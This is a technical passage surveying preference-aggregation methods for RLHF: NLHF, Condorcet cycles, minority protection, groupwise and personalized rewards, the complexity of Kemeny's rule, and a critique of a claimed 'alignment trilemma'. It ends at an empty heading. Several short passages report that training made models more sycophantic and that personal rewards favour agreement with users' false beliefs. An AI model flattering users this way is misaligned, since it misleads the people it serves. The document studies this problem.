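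Training only against the latest version can go round in circles. If the policy always gives A, the best reply is C, then B, then A again. Averaging over versions avoids this, and so can a KL penalty. With a penalty of weight λ on both players, the game has a unique equilibrium, which satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/λ),

where w(y) is the average win rate of y against π* itself. This is the RLHF formula with the reward replaced by a win rate. The important difference is the opponent. RLHF scores an answer against whatever the comparison set contained, and NLHF scores it against what the trained policy gives.

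In the five-annotator example, B came first under RLHF because C was common among its opponents. Suppose the reference policy gives all three answers equally often. At λ = 0.1, the NLHF equilibrium gives A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. At λ = 0.01 it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. (The same λ is a weaker push here than in RLHF, because win rates can't differ by more than 1.)

In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that this kind of training followed majorities and handled cycles better than standard RLHF, and was less affected by irrelevant alternatives. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare when each person gives one comparison. Its main weakness is that it can ignore a minority entirely. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the unpenalized equilibrium always gives A, however much the other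 49% dislike it.

### How often cycles occur

Without the penalty, NLHF spreads probability over several answers only when no answer beats all the others. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely that is. They first prove that, if there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so checking every set of three is enough.

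Cycles are uncommon with only three answers. If every way of dividing the population among the six possible rankings is equally likely, about 6% of divisions produce a cycle.

For larger sets, Liu and colleagues give each answer a fixed weight. Each of m labelers independently draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers, and so on. If m is at least three and the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers n grows. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as

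n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labelers this is 1/√n, so four times as many answers make a Condorcet winner about half as likely. With an even number of labelers it is 1/n. The probability still goes to zero if somewhat less than half of the labelers have arbitrary preferences.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the equilibrium consists of one answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise includes at least three. They conclude that NLHF will usually preserve minority preferences, while fully optimized RLHF collapses to one answer.

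That conclusion seems too strong. The theorems keep the panel of labelers fixed while the number of answers grows. In the population the labelers are drawn from, an answer of weight a beats one of weight b with probability a/(a + b). These Bradley–Terry win rates never form a cycle, so the cycles in the theorems come from the small size of the panel. Suppose one answer has twice the weight of each of 100 equal rivals, so it would win two thirds of the population's votes against any of them. It beats all 100 in fewer than 2% of panels of three labelers, but in more than 95% of panels of 101 labelers.

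Lasting disagreement can also cause cycles, as it does among the painkiller groups, but these theorems don't show how often. When preferences are single-peaked, for example because people differ only in how much detail they want, the median person's ideal beats every other option and there are no cycles.

A mixed policy can also be unfair to minorities. In the painkiller example, 30% of people rank B first, but the lottery picks it only 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote. The fourth answer gets all the probability. When the equilibrium mixes, it uses only answers from the smallest set whose members all beat every answer outside it. A minority's favourite gets no probability if it falls outside that set, however large the minority is.

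### Protecting a minority

Suppose that 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and that their utilities for three answers are as follows.

| Answer | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

A has the highest average welfare and is also the Condorcet winner, so both NLHF and a reward fitted to pooled choices put it first. The minority gets nothing under A. The next table shows the outcomes under other goals.

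| Goal | Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B 91%, C 9% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Highest average with at least 0.3 for the minority | A 50%, B 50% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Proportional to first choices | A 80%, C 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Each group's own favourite | A or C, by group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

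MaxMin-RLHF pursues the objective in the second row, which is to make the outcome for the worst-off group as good as possible. A single reward fitted to pooled choices can't do this, because it ranks A first whether the minority values B at 0.6 or at almost nothing.

The goal does not depend on group size. If the minority made up 1% of users, the policy would be the same, and average welfare would fall from 0.99 to 0.64. The goal also requires the developer to choose a zero point for each group's reward, because pairwise choices don't determine one. Moving one group's zero point can change which group counts as worst off.

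Another method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, avoids choosing a zero point by minimizing the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, object that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from the lowest loss it could reach. Disagreement within a group makes this worse. If the members of one group split 70–30 on every pair, its average logistic loss can't fall below 0.61. A second group that splits 95–5 could reach 0.20, but lowering its loss below 0.61 wouldn't reduce the maximum, so the policy could still be predicting a 55–45 split for that group.

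Setting a minimum level of welfare, as in the third row, is a compromise. According to Brodkey and colleagues, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximize the population's welfare subject to such minimums for protected groups, assuming linear Bradley–Terry rewards. Somebody still has to choose the minimums, and if two groups want incompatible things, there may be no policy that satisfies both.

### Shares in proportion to numbers

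Under proportional rules, a group's influence grows steadily with its size. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Kim and colleagues that looks for a single randomized policy that gives each group's favourite answer a probability proportional to the group's size. The method also limits how much anyone can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Pairwise win rates limit how many people can favour each answer, though they don't always determine the exact share. Anyone who ranks A first prefers it to every other answer, so the share of people who do can't exceed A's lowest win rate. In the painkiller example, the lowest win rates are 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C. These limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit, and a developer could find the proportional policy from anonymous comparisons. If three answers all tie with each other, each limit is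 50%, and the true shares could be almost anything within those limits.

Proportionality depends only on first choices. In the example with two groups, the proportional policy gives the minority 0.20 and has an average of 0.68. Always giving B would keep the same average and give the minority three times as much.

Random answers also give users their favourite less often than always giving the most popular answer. With the 45%, 30% and 25% groups, a random user gets their favourite 45% of the time if the model always gives A, but only 35.5% of the time under the proportional policy. The maximal lottery happens to give the same 35.5%. In return, every group's favourite is sometimes given, which matters more for people who ask many questions, or for the range of views the public encounters, than for someone who asks once.

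### A guarantee for every named group

All users do best in the last row of the table, where the model is given each user's group. If the groups are disjoint, a developer can run NLHF separately for each. But a user may belong to several groups, such as people over 60, doctors and parents, and can receive only one answer. Training separately for every combination of K groups could mean solving up to 2^K problems, each with little data.

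In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues proposed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) for this case. It works on one prompt with a fixed list of m answers:

1. The developer names the groups in advance. Each gets its own lottery over the answers and a weight.
2. A user arrives, and the algorithm mixes the lotteries of all the groups that user belongs to.
3. The user compares two answers. In the active version, the algorithm draws one from the current mixture and the other at random from the rest.
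4. The algorithm shifts each of those groups' lotteries towards the answer that won. It also raises the weights of groups whose lotteries would have done better than the mixture.
5. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

With enough comparisons, no fixed lottery within the KL limit beats this policy by more than a small margin on average in any group. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, then the distortion bound of about 2.5 at η = 5, which NLHF guarantees only for the whole population, holds for every group. For a group whose members share a favourite answer, the bound approaches 1 if the KL limit allows the policy to always give that answer.

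The number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but the constants are large. For one prompt with four answers, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 190,000 comparisons from a group that makes up a fifth of the population to ensure that no lottery beats the policy by more than 55% to 45%.

The experiments used far less data. In one, Brodkey and colleagues converted ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people into one simulated comparison per person. They placed people in six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. In the other, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows distortion in the group that did worst, averaged over repeated runs. A value of 1.08 means the best fixed lottery for that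 group would have given it 8% more welfare.

| Method | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing uniformly at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, NLHF did worse by this measure than picking at random. It raised welfare in the population as a whole but lowered it in several groups. Most of GLHF's advantage came from the group information, since the same algorithm without it did about as badly as NLHF. The advantage persisted when the researchers added Bradley–Terry noise to the choices.

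These are small, exploratory tests. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and the personas are synthetic. Neither test trained a language model to write answers. A deployed version would also need to know users' group memberships, which may be sensitive, and it guarantees nothing for groups that nobody specified.

### Several rewards instead of one

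A developer can also fit several rewards that rank answers differently. The usual approach fits one reward to each cluster of annotators. In 2025, Halpern and three coauthors of the survey proposed a method that needs no clusters, predefined groups or annotator identities. It fits a small ensemble of rewards so that, for every pair of answers, the share of rewards that score one answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it.

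For the painkiller answers, three rewards with weights of 45%, 30% and 25% reproduce all the win rates exactly, although no single reward can reproduce even the majority preference on every pair. An ensemble of rewards like this can stay fairly small even when the population holds thousands of different views. If it could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen people, its win rate on a typical pair would be off by at most about ten percentage points, or about five with 100 people.

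A developer can train a separate policy on each reward, but then has to decide how to use the policies. Halpern and colleagues mention showing several answers side by side, condensing them into a consensus statement, choosing the policy that best fits a user's stated preferences, or picking a policy at random.

But an ensemble can match the win rates without finding the real groups. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, an ensemble with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B produces the same win rates. A developer who picks one of its policies at random would give B half the time, although nobody ranks B first.

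An ensemble also preserves mistakes. If everyone would prefer the correct answer on reflection, but careless reading leads them to choose the wrong one 30% of the time, then 30% of the ensemble's weight goes to rewards that score the wrong answer higher. The method therefore suits questions of taste and value much better than questions of fact.

### Personal models

Personal models go furthest and fit a reward to each user, usually by estimating only where that person's preferences lie on a few shared dimensions. According to Halpern and colleagues, small user-specific additions to a shared model can then adapt its answers to that user.

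A few comparisons are enough to tell clearly different types of user apart. Suppose two equally common types prefer opposite answers, and each user picks their type's preferred answer 80% of the time. One comparison then identifies a user's type correctly 80% of the time, three comparisons 90% of the time, and five 94% of the time. Learning subtle tastes along many dimensions takes hundreds of comparisons, as calculated earlier.

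Developers can also adapt a model to each user without fitting a personal reward. Brodkey and colleagues point to ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, which OpenAI described in 2023 and 2024. These features add information about the user to the model's context, and the underlying model can still come from ordinary pooled training.

Halpern and colleagues report concerns that personalization will narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and note that some researchers want to limit it. For example, a user who believes a false claim about vaccines may prefer answers that agree with it. Other people's votes count against those answers in a pooled reward, but a personal reward is trained only on the user's own votes, so it rewards agreement. In PRISM-X, even pooled training made models more sycophantic, and a personal reward removes one of the few checks on sycophancy.

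A developer could personalize length, tone and level of detail while keeping the same standard of accuracy for everyone. The boundary isn't always clear, since leaving out a caveat makes an answer both shorter and less accurate. It would help to test whether users with different views get the same facts when they ask the same question.

### Rules that bind everyone

Personal and groupwise methods can't settle cases where an answer affects people other than the user. Someone who asks for help stalking a former partner may be very satisfied with a detailed reply, but the preferences of the former partner, who isn't in the conversation, have to count too.

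Random policies don't suit such questions either. If 10% of people think the model should answer a dangerous request and the model therefore answers 10% of the time, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting the answer at least once. A limit has to apply every time, so setting one requires choosing a single rule and overruling the people who wanted another.

The developer also has to make decisions about the methods, such as which groups to name, what minimum to guarantee them and how much to personalize. These decisions affect everyone, so they raise the same problem of combining different opinions.

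But there are far fewer such rules than possible answers. If there are only a few dozen, a developer can ask thousands of people about each one, let them rank all the options, and explain the consequences before they vote, which would be impossible with millions of pairs of answers. The developer can also publish the voting rule in advance and require more than a bare majority where a mistake would do serious harm. The public vote on principles for Anthropic's constitution was a step in this direction, though the company still decided how to turn the results into a constitution and train on it.

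## Which aggregation rules can be computed

After thousands of people have ranked a few dozen rules for a model's behaviour, a developer has to combine their rankings. The Borda count does this using only addition. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences, and 30 options have about 2.7 × 10³² possible rankings. A developer who wants to use Kemeny's rule therefore needs to know whether the result can be computed without checking every ranking.

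### Easy and hard problems

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square of the number of answers. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, including many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of work have found none. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. An *approximation algorithm* returns a solution that is provably within some factor of the best one.

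If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every algorithm for an NP-hard aggregation rule takes more than polynomial time or gives a wrong answer on some inputs. Those inputs may be rare, and a particular set of votes may still be easy to aggregate. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be slow in practice, because the exponent can be large.

The table covers the main rules discussed so far, for the case where the developer has a list of m answers and knows how people compare them.

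| Rule | Calculation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, Copeland | Add up each answer's wins | About m² additions |
| Bradley–Terry with free or linear scores | Minimize a convex function | Polynomial |
| Maximal lottery | Solve one linear program | Polynomial |
| Smallest slack | Solve one linear program, after breaking any cycles | Polynomial |
| Leximax Copeland | Solve up to about m²/2 linear programs | Polynomial |
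| Kemeny | Search m! rankings | NP-hard, even with three voters |

The Bradley–Terry loss is not convex when the reward model is a neural network trained end to end, so the table's entry applies only to simpler models.

For a maximal lottery, let g(y, z) be the margin of y over z. The linear program looks for probabilities p(y) that add up to 1 and satisfy

Σ p(y)·g(y, z) ≥ 0 for every answer z, summing over y.

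With 1,000 answers, the problem has 1,000 unknowns and about as many constraints, which an ordinary computer can handle. Collecting the votes is much harder, because there are 499,500 margins to estimate, and at 2,400 labels each, that would take about 1.2 billion labels.

Nasipuri and colleagues timed their test on the Habermas Machine data, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. The smallest-slack program took 309 seconds, the version with a penalty took 722, and the Bradley–Terry fit took 2,979. Leximax Copeland could have required about two million linear programs, which would take 23 days at one second each.

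When majority preferences form cycles, their method requires the developer to first drop some of them, and dropping as few as possible is NP-hard. Finding the linear reward that reverses the fewest preferences also leads to an optimization program that they can't solve efficiently. They use approximations for both problems.

### Kemeny's rule on a cycle

In the painkiller example with unequal groups, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45. Checking every ranking is easy with three answers.

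| Ranking | Contradicted preferences per 100 people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 110 |
| B, C, A | 140 |
| B, A, C | 150 |
| C, A, B | 150 |
| A, C, B | 160 |
| C, B, A | 190 |

Every ranking contradicts at least the minority on each pair, which adds up to 30 + 25 + 45 = 100. Overruling a majority adds its margin to this total. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, uses this fact to restate the problem as removing all cycles by overruling majorities with the smallest total margin. Here it is enough to overrule the narrowest majority, C over A, which adds 10.

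With more answers, cycles overlap and this shortcut fails. Suppose A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C and D by 10 each, C and D each beat A by 4, and C beats D by 2. Overruling the two 4-vote majorities against A gives the ranking A, B, C, D, with overruled margins totaling 8 votes. Overruling A's win over B instead gives B, C, D, A, which is the best ranking because it overrules a margin of only 6. When dozens of cycles overlap, whether to overrule one majority depends on which others are overruled.

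Kemeny aggregation is easy with one or two voters, because any voter's own ranking is optimal, but it is NP-hard with three. Peters and, independently, Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the hardness result in July 2026, settling a question that had been open for 25 years. Peters credits the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra with finding his proof, which he then simplified with the help of AI models.

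Both proofs start from the known NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters represents each node by six blocks of candidates and arranges the votes so that exactly two orders of these blocks are optimal, one for each group the node could be in. Two further candidates represent each link, and placing them adds fewer disagreements with the votes if the link's ends are in different groups. The best ranking therefore gives the best split, so a fast algorithm for Kemeny's rule would solve the network problem too.

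These elections look nothing like a panel comparing chatbot answers. For a network of only ten nodes, Peters's construction has almost 900 million candidates.

Madarasi also identifies a large class of votes for which the Kemeny ranking is easy to compute. If more than two thirds of voters agree on every pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle, so they give the Kemeny ranking directly. A cycle would require A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, with fewer than a third of voters dissenting from each result. Some voter would then have to agree with all three results, which is impossible for a consistent ranking. Some cases are hard again if majorities can be as small as exactly two thirds.

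The best ranking of a short list can also be computed. When a program builds a ranking from the top down, the penalty for adding the next answer depends on which answers are already above it, but not on their order, so the program needs to store only one best order for each subset. Thirty answers have about 1.1 billion subsets, which a large computer can work through. Sixty have about 10¹⁸, which is too many unless the answers split into smaller groups where a majority prefers every answer in one group to every answer in the next. The program can then rank each group separately and put the preferred group on top.

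### How good the approximations are

Sorting answers by how many votes they lose gives a ranking that contradicts at most five times as many preferences as Kemeny's. Nasipuri and colleagues take this result from a 2010 paper by Coppersmith and colleagues. If everyone has ranked all the answers, sorting this way gives the Borda order. An ideal Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order, so it also approximates Kemeny's rule to within a factor of five.

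A developer with complete rankings can get a better guarantee by choosing the annotator whose ranking contradicts the fewest preferences. Two annotators' rankings differ on at most as many pairs of items as the total on which each differs from the Kemeny ranking. Averaging over all pairs of annotators shows that a randomly chosen annotator's ranking contradicts, on average, at most twice as many preferences as the Kemeny ranking does, and the best annotator's ranking does at least as well as that average. Peters cites approximation methods including a 2007 algorithm by Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy, which can come as close to the optimum as the user likes in polynomial time, although the running time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

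These guarantees are less useful for RLHF than they appear, because they cover the whole ranking, while strong optimization depends mostly on which answer ranks first. In the earlier example with five annotators, the Borda ranking contradicts five preferences, only one more than the Kemeny ranking, but the two rankings put different answers first. For a short list, computing the exact Kemeny ranking is safer.

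### When the candidates are all possible texts

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments), a language model can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Halpern and colleagues describe the set of possible answers as effectively unbounded. No aggregation rule can list them all, so a developer has to sample answers and generalize from the sample.

Sampling works well for some rules. A developer can estimate an answer's Borda score to within two percentage points by comparing it once with each of 2,400 random answers, however many possible texts there are. Confirming a Condorcet winner is much harder because it must beat every other text. An answer that beats 300 sampled opponents could still lose to about 1% of the answers the model produces.

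A reward model can score any text on request, so a developer doesn't have to write out a ranking. But the developer still doesn't know which text scores highest.

Suppose an excellent answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. A million samples will include it 63% of the time, and three million 95% of the time. If answers are 500 tokens long, drawing a million for each of the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for reinforcement learning would take about 15 trillion tokens.

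The formula for π* doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the rare answer during training. If 80% of people prefer that answer to each of the usual ones, its fitted reward is about 1.39 higher than theirs. With λ = 0.1, this small advantage is enough for the ideal policy to give the answer about half the time, even though a training run might never produce it.

### Whether comparisons make reinforcement learning harder

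Comparisons carry less information than the numerical reward that standard reinforcement learning receives for each attempt, but Wang and colleagues prove that learning from them mostly doesn't require a more difficult algorithm. Their method saves labels by asking people only about outputs whose reward is still uncertain, and it can supply rewards to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. If that algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward, it needs no more attempts than it would with the true reward.

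Maximal lotteries can also be approximated when preferences depend only on the final outcome. Two copies of a learning algorithm each produce an outcome, and an annotator chooses between them. The copy that produced the chosen outcome receives a reward, and the other receives a penalty. If the algorithm's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average of its policies approaches a maximal lottery.

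The first result requires the developer to know the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. An example adapted from the paper shows why. In it, 70% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 90.3% prefer A to C. The logistic curve fits these percentages if the reward gap is 0.85 between A and B and 1.39 between B and C. A curve with a straight middle section fits them equally well with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. A policy that gives A 61% of the time and C otherwise is worse than always giving B if the logistic curve is right, but better if the other curve is.

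Even with a known curve, the problem is very hard, though comparisons may add little to the difficulty. In the simplest setting, the number of attempts in Wang and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to the number of distinct situations the system can face, and in text every partial answer is a different situation. One of their guarantees for maximal lotteries depends instead on the number of features, d, but it requires on the order of d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ attempts, where H is the number of steps and ε is the permitted error. For ten features, ten steps and an error of 0.1, this polynomial bound is 10²⁸ attempts, which is more than any developer could run.

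### Why a good base model matters

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse the cost of search by counting two things separately, the labels a method requests and the answers it samples from the model. They assume policies of the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)/λ),

where φ gives each answer d fixed features. Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). In the example of the rare answer, this is about 500,000. Roughly speaking, it is the number of answers one has to draw from the reference policy before a good one turns up.

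When coverage is poor, a version of DPO that keeps sampling from the current policy can require as many labels as the coverage ratio, because it finds the good answer only by chance. Adding an exploration bonus reduces this to on the order of d²/ε² labels, regardless of coverage. But the bonus makes the training objective non-convex, and nobody knows whether that objective can be minimized in polynomial time.

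The number of samples is harder to reduce. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with a single good answer that the reference policy rarely gives. A method can draw from the reference policy until the answer appears, or it can try different values of θ until one makes the answer likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features. If rewards span a range of about 1 and there are at least 1/λ³ features, any method must either request labels for a fixed share of all possible answers or draw a number of samples proportional to the smaller of the coverage ratio and e^(1/(2λ)). When λ = 0.05, e^(1/(2λ)) is about 22,000.

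Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit while using few labels:

1. Sample many pairs of answers from the reference policy, and request feedback only when a pair differs in ways that earlier pairs have not covered.
2. Fit a reward to the feedback.
3. Draw more answers from the reference policy, and accept each with a probability that rises with its fitted reward. Treat the reward as zero where the first step left it too uncertain.
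4. Request feedback on an accepted answer, add it to the data, and repeat from step 2.

The first step can use extra samples to improve coverage without using many more labels. The total number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage ratio times the square of the number of labels. The finished policy is also slow, since one answer can take about as many draws as the coverage ratio. Foster and colleagues prove that methods which explore only with policies of the form above, and return one of them, cannot be efficient in both labels and running time.

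Searching token by token can take much less computation than searching over whole answers. If the best policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the reference policy does, it makes the whole answer about a million times as likely. Under an additional assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the factor of two instead of the factor of a million.

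The lower bound also assumes that no other answer leads to the good one. Real answers often improve gradually. Suppose the excellent answer combines ten improvements, each with a one-in-four chance of appearing, and people reward each one. Sampling all ten at once takes about a million attempts, but a policy that learns one improvement at a time needs only a few samples for each. Ordinary training can therefore reach some answers that the reference policy almost never gives. It is least likely to find an answer that works only when several unusual choices appear together, such as a new proof.

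A developer who suspects that good answers are missing can have people write some. One written answer may cost far less than a million samples, and training on it before reinforcement learning begins makes similar answers more likely.

### Fitting several types of annotator

Finding groups of annotators can be hard even when there are few answers. Fitting a linear reward to each group is a convex problem if the developer knows who belongs to it, and assigning each annotator to the best-fitting reward is easy if the developer knows the rewards. Methods that must learn both usually alternate between these steps and can get stuck at a local optimum.

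For example, suppose half the annotators like detail and half dislike it, and each picks the answer that suits them 95% of the time. Independently, half like jokes and half don't, and they choose by that taste 73% of the time. Half the comparisons vary only the detail and half vary only the jokes. If the first guess happens to group annotators by their taste in jokes, each group is evenly divided about detail. Neither fitted reward then depends on detail, so no annotator would fit better in the other group. The average loss is 0.64, whereas grouping annotators by their taste for detail would reduce it to 0.45. Restarting from several random groupings makes this worse result less likely but doesn't guarantee the best one.

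With anonymous ratings, the problem can be NP-hard even if two linear rewards fit the data perfectly. Suppose many answers each have a single, different feature and two ratings, 0 and some positive number. Each feature must then be worth 0 to one type of annotator and the positive number to the other. Another answer has all the features, and its only rating is half the sum of the positive numbers. To fit this rating, the developer has to divide the numbers into two sets with equal sums, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

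Annotator identifiers make such cases less likely, because all of one person's labels must belong to the same type. With a few dozen comparisons from each person, a developer can roughly estimate individual tastes and then group people who are clearly similar.

### Preparing for the worst case

Protecting the worst-off group is computationally easy if the developer has a list of answers and knows each group's utilities. One linear program finds the probabilities of giving each answer that maximize the welfare of whichever group is worst off.

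Corrupted labels are harder to handle, and how hard depends on what the developer wants. Suppose an adversary may have flipped up to 500 of 10,000 labels, which it could have done in about 10⁸⁶⁰ ways. For a given reward, the worst case is easy to find. Flipping a label raises the logistic loss by exactly the reward gap in favour of the answer originally labelled better, so the most damaging flips are the 500 with the largest gaps. With linear rewards, the worst-case loss is also convex, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Training a reward to withstand the flips is therefore tractable, though the resulting reward may be very conservative.

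To find the flipped labels, the developer has to choose which 500 labels to ignore as well as which reward to fit to the rest. The loss is then the minimum of many convex functions, one for each choice of 500 labels. Such a minimum is usually not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a local minimum that ignores the wrong labels.

When an adversary can write any prompt, the computation needed to search over text becomes a problem again. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a developer needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer. An attacker who knows what kind of prompt to try may need far fewer.

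### Finding the source of the difficulty

Combining people's votes can be easy to compute, as the Borda count shows. Kemeny's ranking is hard to compute because of how the rule is defined, and a developer can avoid the difficulty by using a short list, an approximation or a different rule. Finding rare answers takes a lot of computation because the space of texts is so large, and this would be true even if everyone agreed and the reward model were perfect.

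A developer can test whether the main problem is the voting rule, the reward model or the policy's search. The developer can take eight answers to each of 100 prompts and have ten people compare all 28 pairs per prompt, which requires 28,000 labels. With eight answers, a program can compute every rule in the table almost instantly. If Borda and Kemeny put different answers first, the choice of rule deserves attention. If the reward model disagrees with the panel's Borda order, its fit or training data is probably at fault. The developer can then add an answer to each prompt from a skilled writer or a stronger model and have the panel compare it with the other eight. If the new answers usually win, the policy's search is missing good answers, and changing the voting rule won't fix that.

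## The claim that representative, robust and affordable training is impossible

When a rule is hard to compute, a developer can often choose another, and when a good answer is rare, the developer can often have someone write it. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a position paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, claims that RLHF faces a more general barrier, which it calls the Alignment Trilemma. It argues that no RLHF system can represent a diverse population, withstand attacks and stay affordable all at once.

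### Three requirements and a bound

The trilemma concerns three requirements:

- *ε-representativeness*: the system's estimate of the average value across the population is within ε of the truth.
- *Polynomial tractability*: the number of labels and computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- *δ-robustness*: a randomly drawn perturbation, such as a reworded prompt or a change in what users ask, causes a failure with probability at most δ.

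For a global population, Sahoo and colleagues ask for an ε of at most 0.01 and a δ of at most 0.001. They say that meeting both takes at least on the order of

κ·2^d/(ε²nδ)

operations, where d is the number of dimensions that describe a context and κ is a further factor. Each extra dimension doubles the cost. They also say that current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 samples from homogeneous annotator pools, whereas true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million. On their account, developers have kept training affordable by giving up representativeness, which helps explain why trained models flatter users, amplify majority biases and collapse to a few preferred answers.

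A developer who has to guarantee good behaviour for everyone in every context seems to need labels from every context. What people want from an answer depends on who is asking, where, for what purpose and much else, and just thirty yes-or-no properties distinguish about a billion contexts. Opinion may split differently in each one, and an attacker can look for the context where the model does worst.

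Sahoo and colleagues recommend relaxing the requirements deliberately. Developers could ask users about points of disagreement instead of collecting all preferences in advance, model group and individual preferences separately, and spend money on underrepresented populations before making small improvements for the majority. They also want developers to disclose how far a system falls short on each requirement. These recommendations could be good advice even if the bound were wrong.

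Other papers use the same name differently. *The Alignment Trilemma*, also from a 2025 workshop, is about conflicts between direct alignment, capability preservation and "meta-alignment". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) includes an Alignment Trilemma in a conceptual framework for comparing research on evaluation and safety. The framework is meant to clarify hypotheses and terminology, so its use of the term is not independent evidence for the RLHF bound.

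### Problems with the bound

Sahoo and colleagues say they prove their result, but they state the bound without a proof. In the limitations section, they describe the results as "complexity sketches" and concede that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings.

The formula is also hard to interpret, because n is in the denominator. If n is the size of the population, the lower bound on computing is smaller for eight billion people than for a village. If n is the number of labels, the bound falls as the developer collects more data to process. The paper also uses m for both the number of annotators and the number of comparisons, which can differ enormously. Anthropic's HH dataset has 115 annotators, far below the range the paper gives for current systems, and 169,352 comparisons, far above it.

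The paper estimates a total of 10¹⁶ to 10⁵¹ operations. At the chosen thresholds, 1/(ε²δ) is 10⁷. If κ and n cancel out, the low estimate corresponds to d = 30 and the high one to d ≈ 146. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it could complete 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds, but no computer could complete 10⁵¹. Whether the bound matters therefore depends almost entirely on d, the number of dimensions of a context, and it is unclear how anyone would measure that.

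Unlimited computing power would also not fix the problems that the trilemma is supposed to explain. A reward model that fit the PRISM-X ratings perfectly would still reward sycophancy, and a small λ would still collapse the policy to one answer.

### How many people it takes to measure an average

The first requirement is much cheaper than the trilemma suggests. Suppose a policy is fixed in advance and each person's value for it lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the average over m randomly drawn people differs from the population average by ε or more with probability at most

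2·exp(−2mε²).

Setting this to 0.001 with ε = 0.01 gives

m = ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.01²) = 7.6/0.0002 ≈ 38,000.

The formula does not depend on population size, so 38,000 people are enough for a country or the whole world. If each spent ten minutes on the task and earned $28 to $90 an hour, as Community Alignment's annotators did, the labour would cost between about $180,000 and $570,000.

Sahoo and colleagues put the error of current systems at about 0.3 with around 1,000 samples. But with 99.9% confidence, 1,000 randomly drawn people would give an error below about 0.06, and 42 people would be enough for an error of 0.3. If current systems are off by 0.3, the likely reason is who the annotators are or what the developer asks them, not a shortage of labels.

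Finding the best of many policies takes more people than measuring one, but only moderately more. By the same calculation, estimating the average value of each of 10¹⁰⁰ policies at once, to within 0.01, takes about 1.2 million people. But each person would have to supply a value for every policy. In practice a reward model has to predict those values, and comparisons do not put them on a common scale.

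An accurate average is also a weak form of representation. In the earlier example with a 20% minority, a developer who always gives answer A and measures its average value of 0.80 to within 0.01 has satisfied the definition, although the minority gets nothing. Representing groups separately requires more people. Estimating every group's average to within 0.01 takes about 10 million people in total for 160 groups, and about 100 million for 1,350 groups. This calculation is one way to arrive at the range that Sahoo and colleagues give, but the number of people needed grows only slightly faster than the number of groups, not exponentially.

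### When the cost does become exponential

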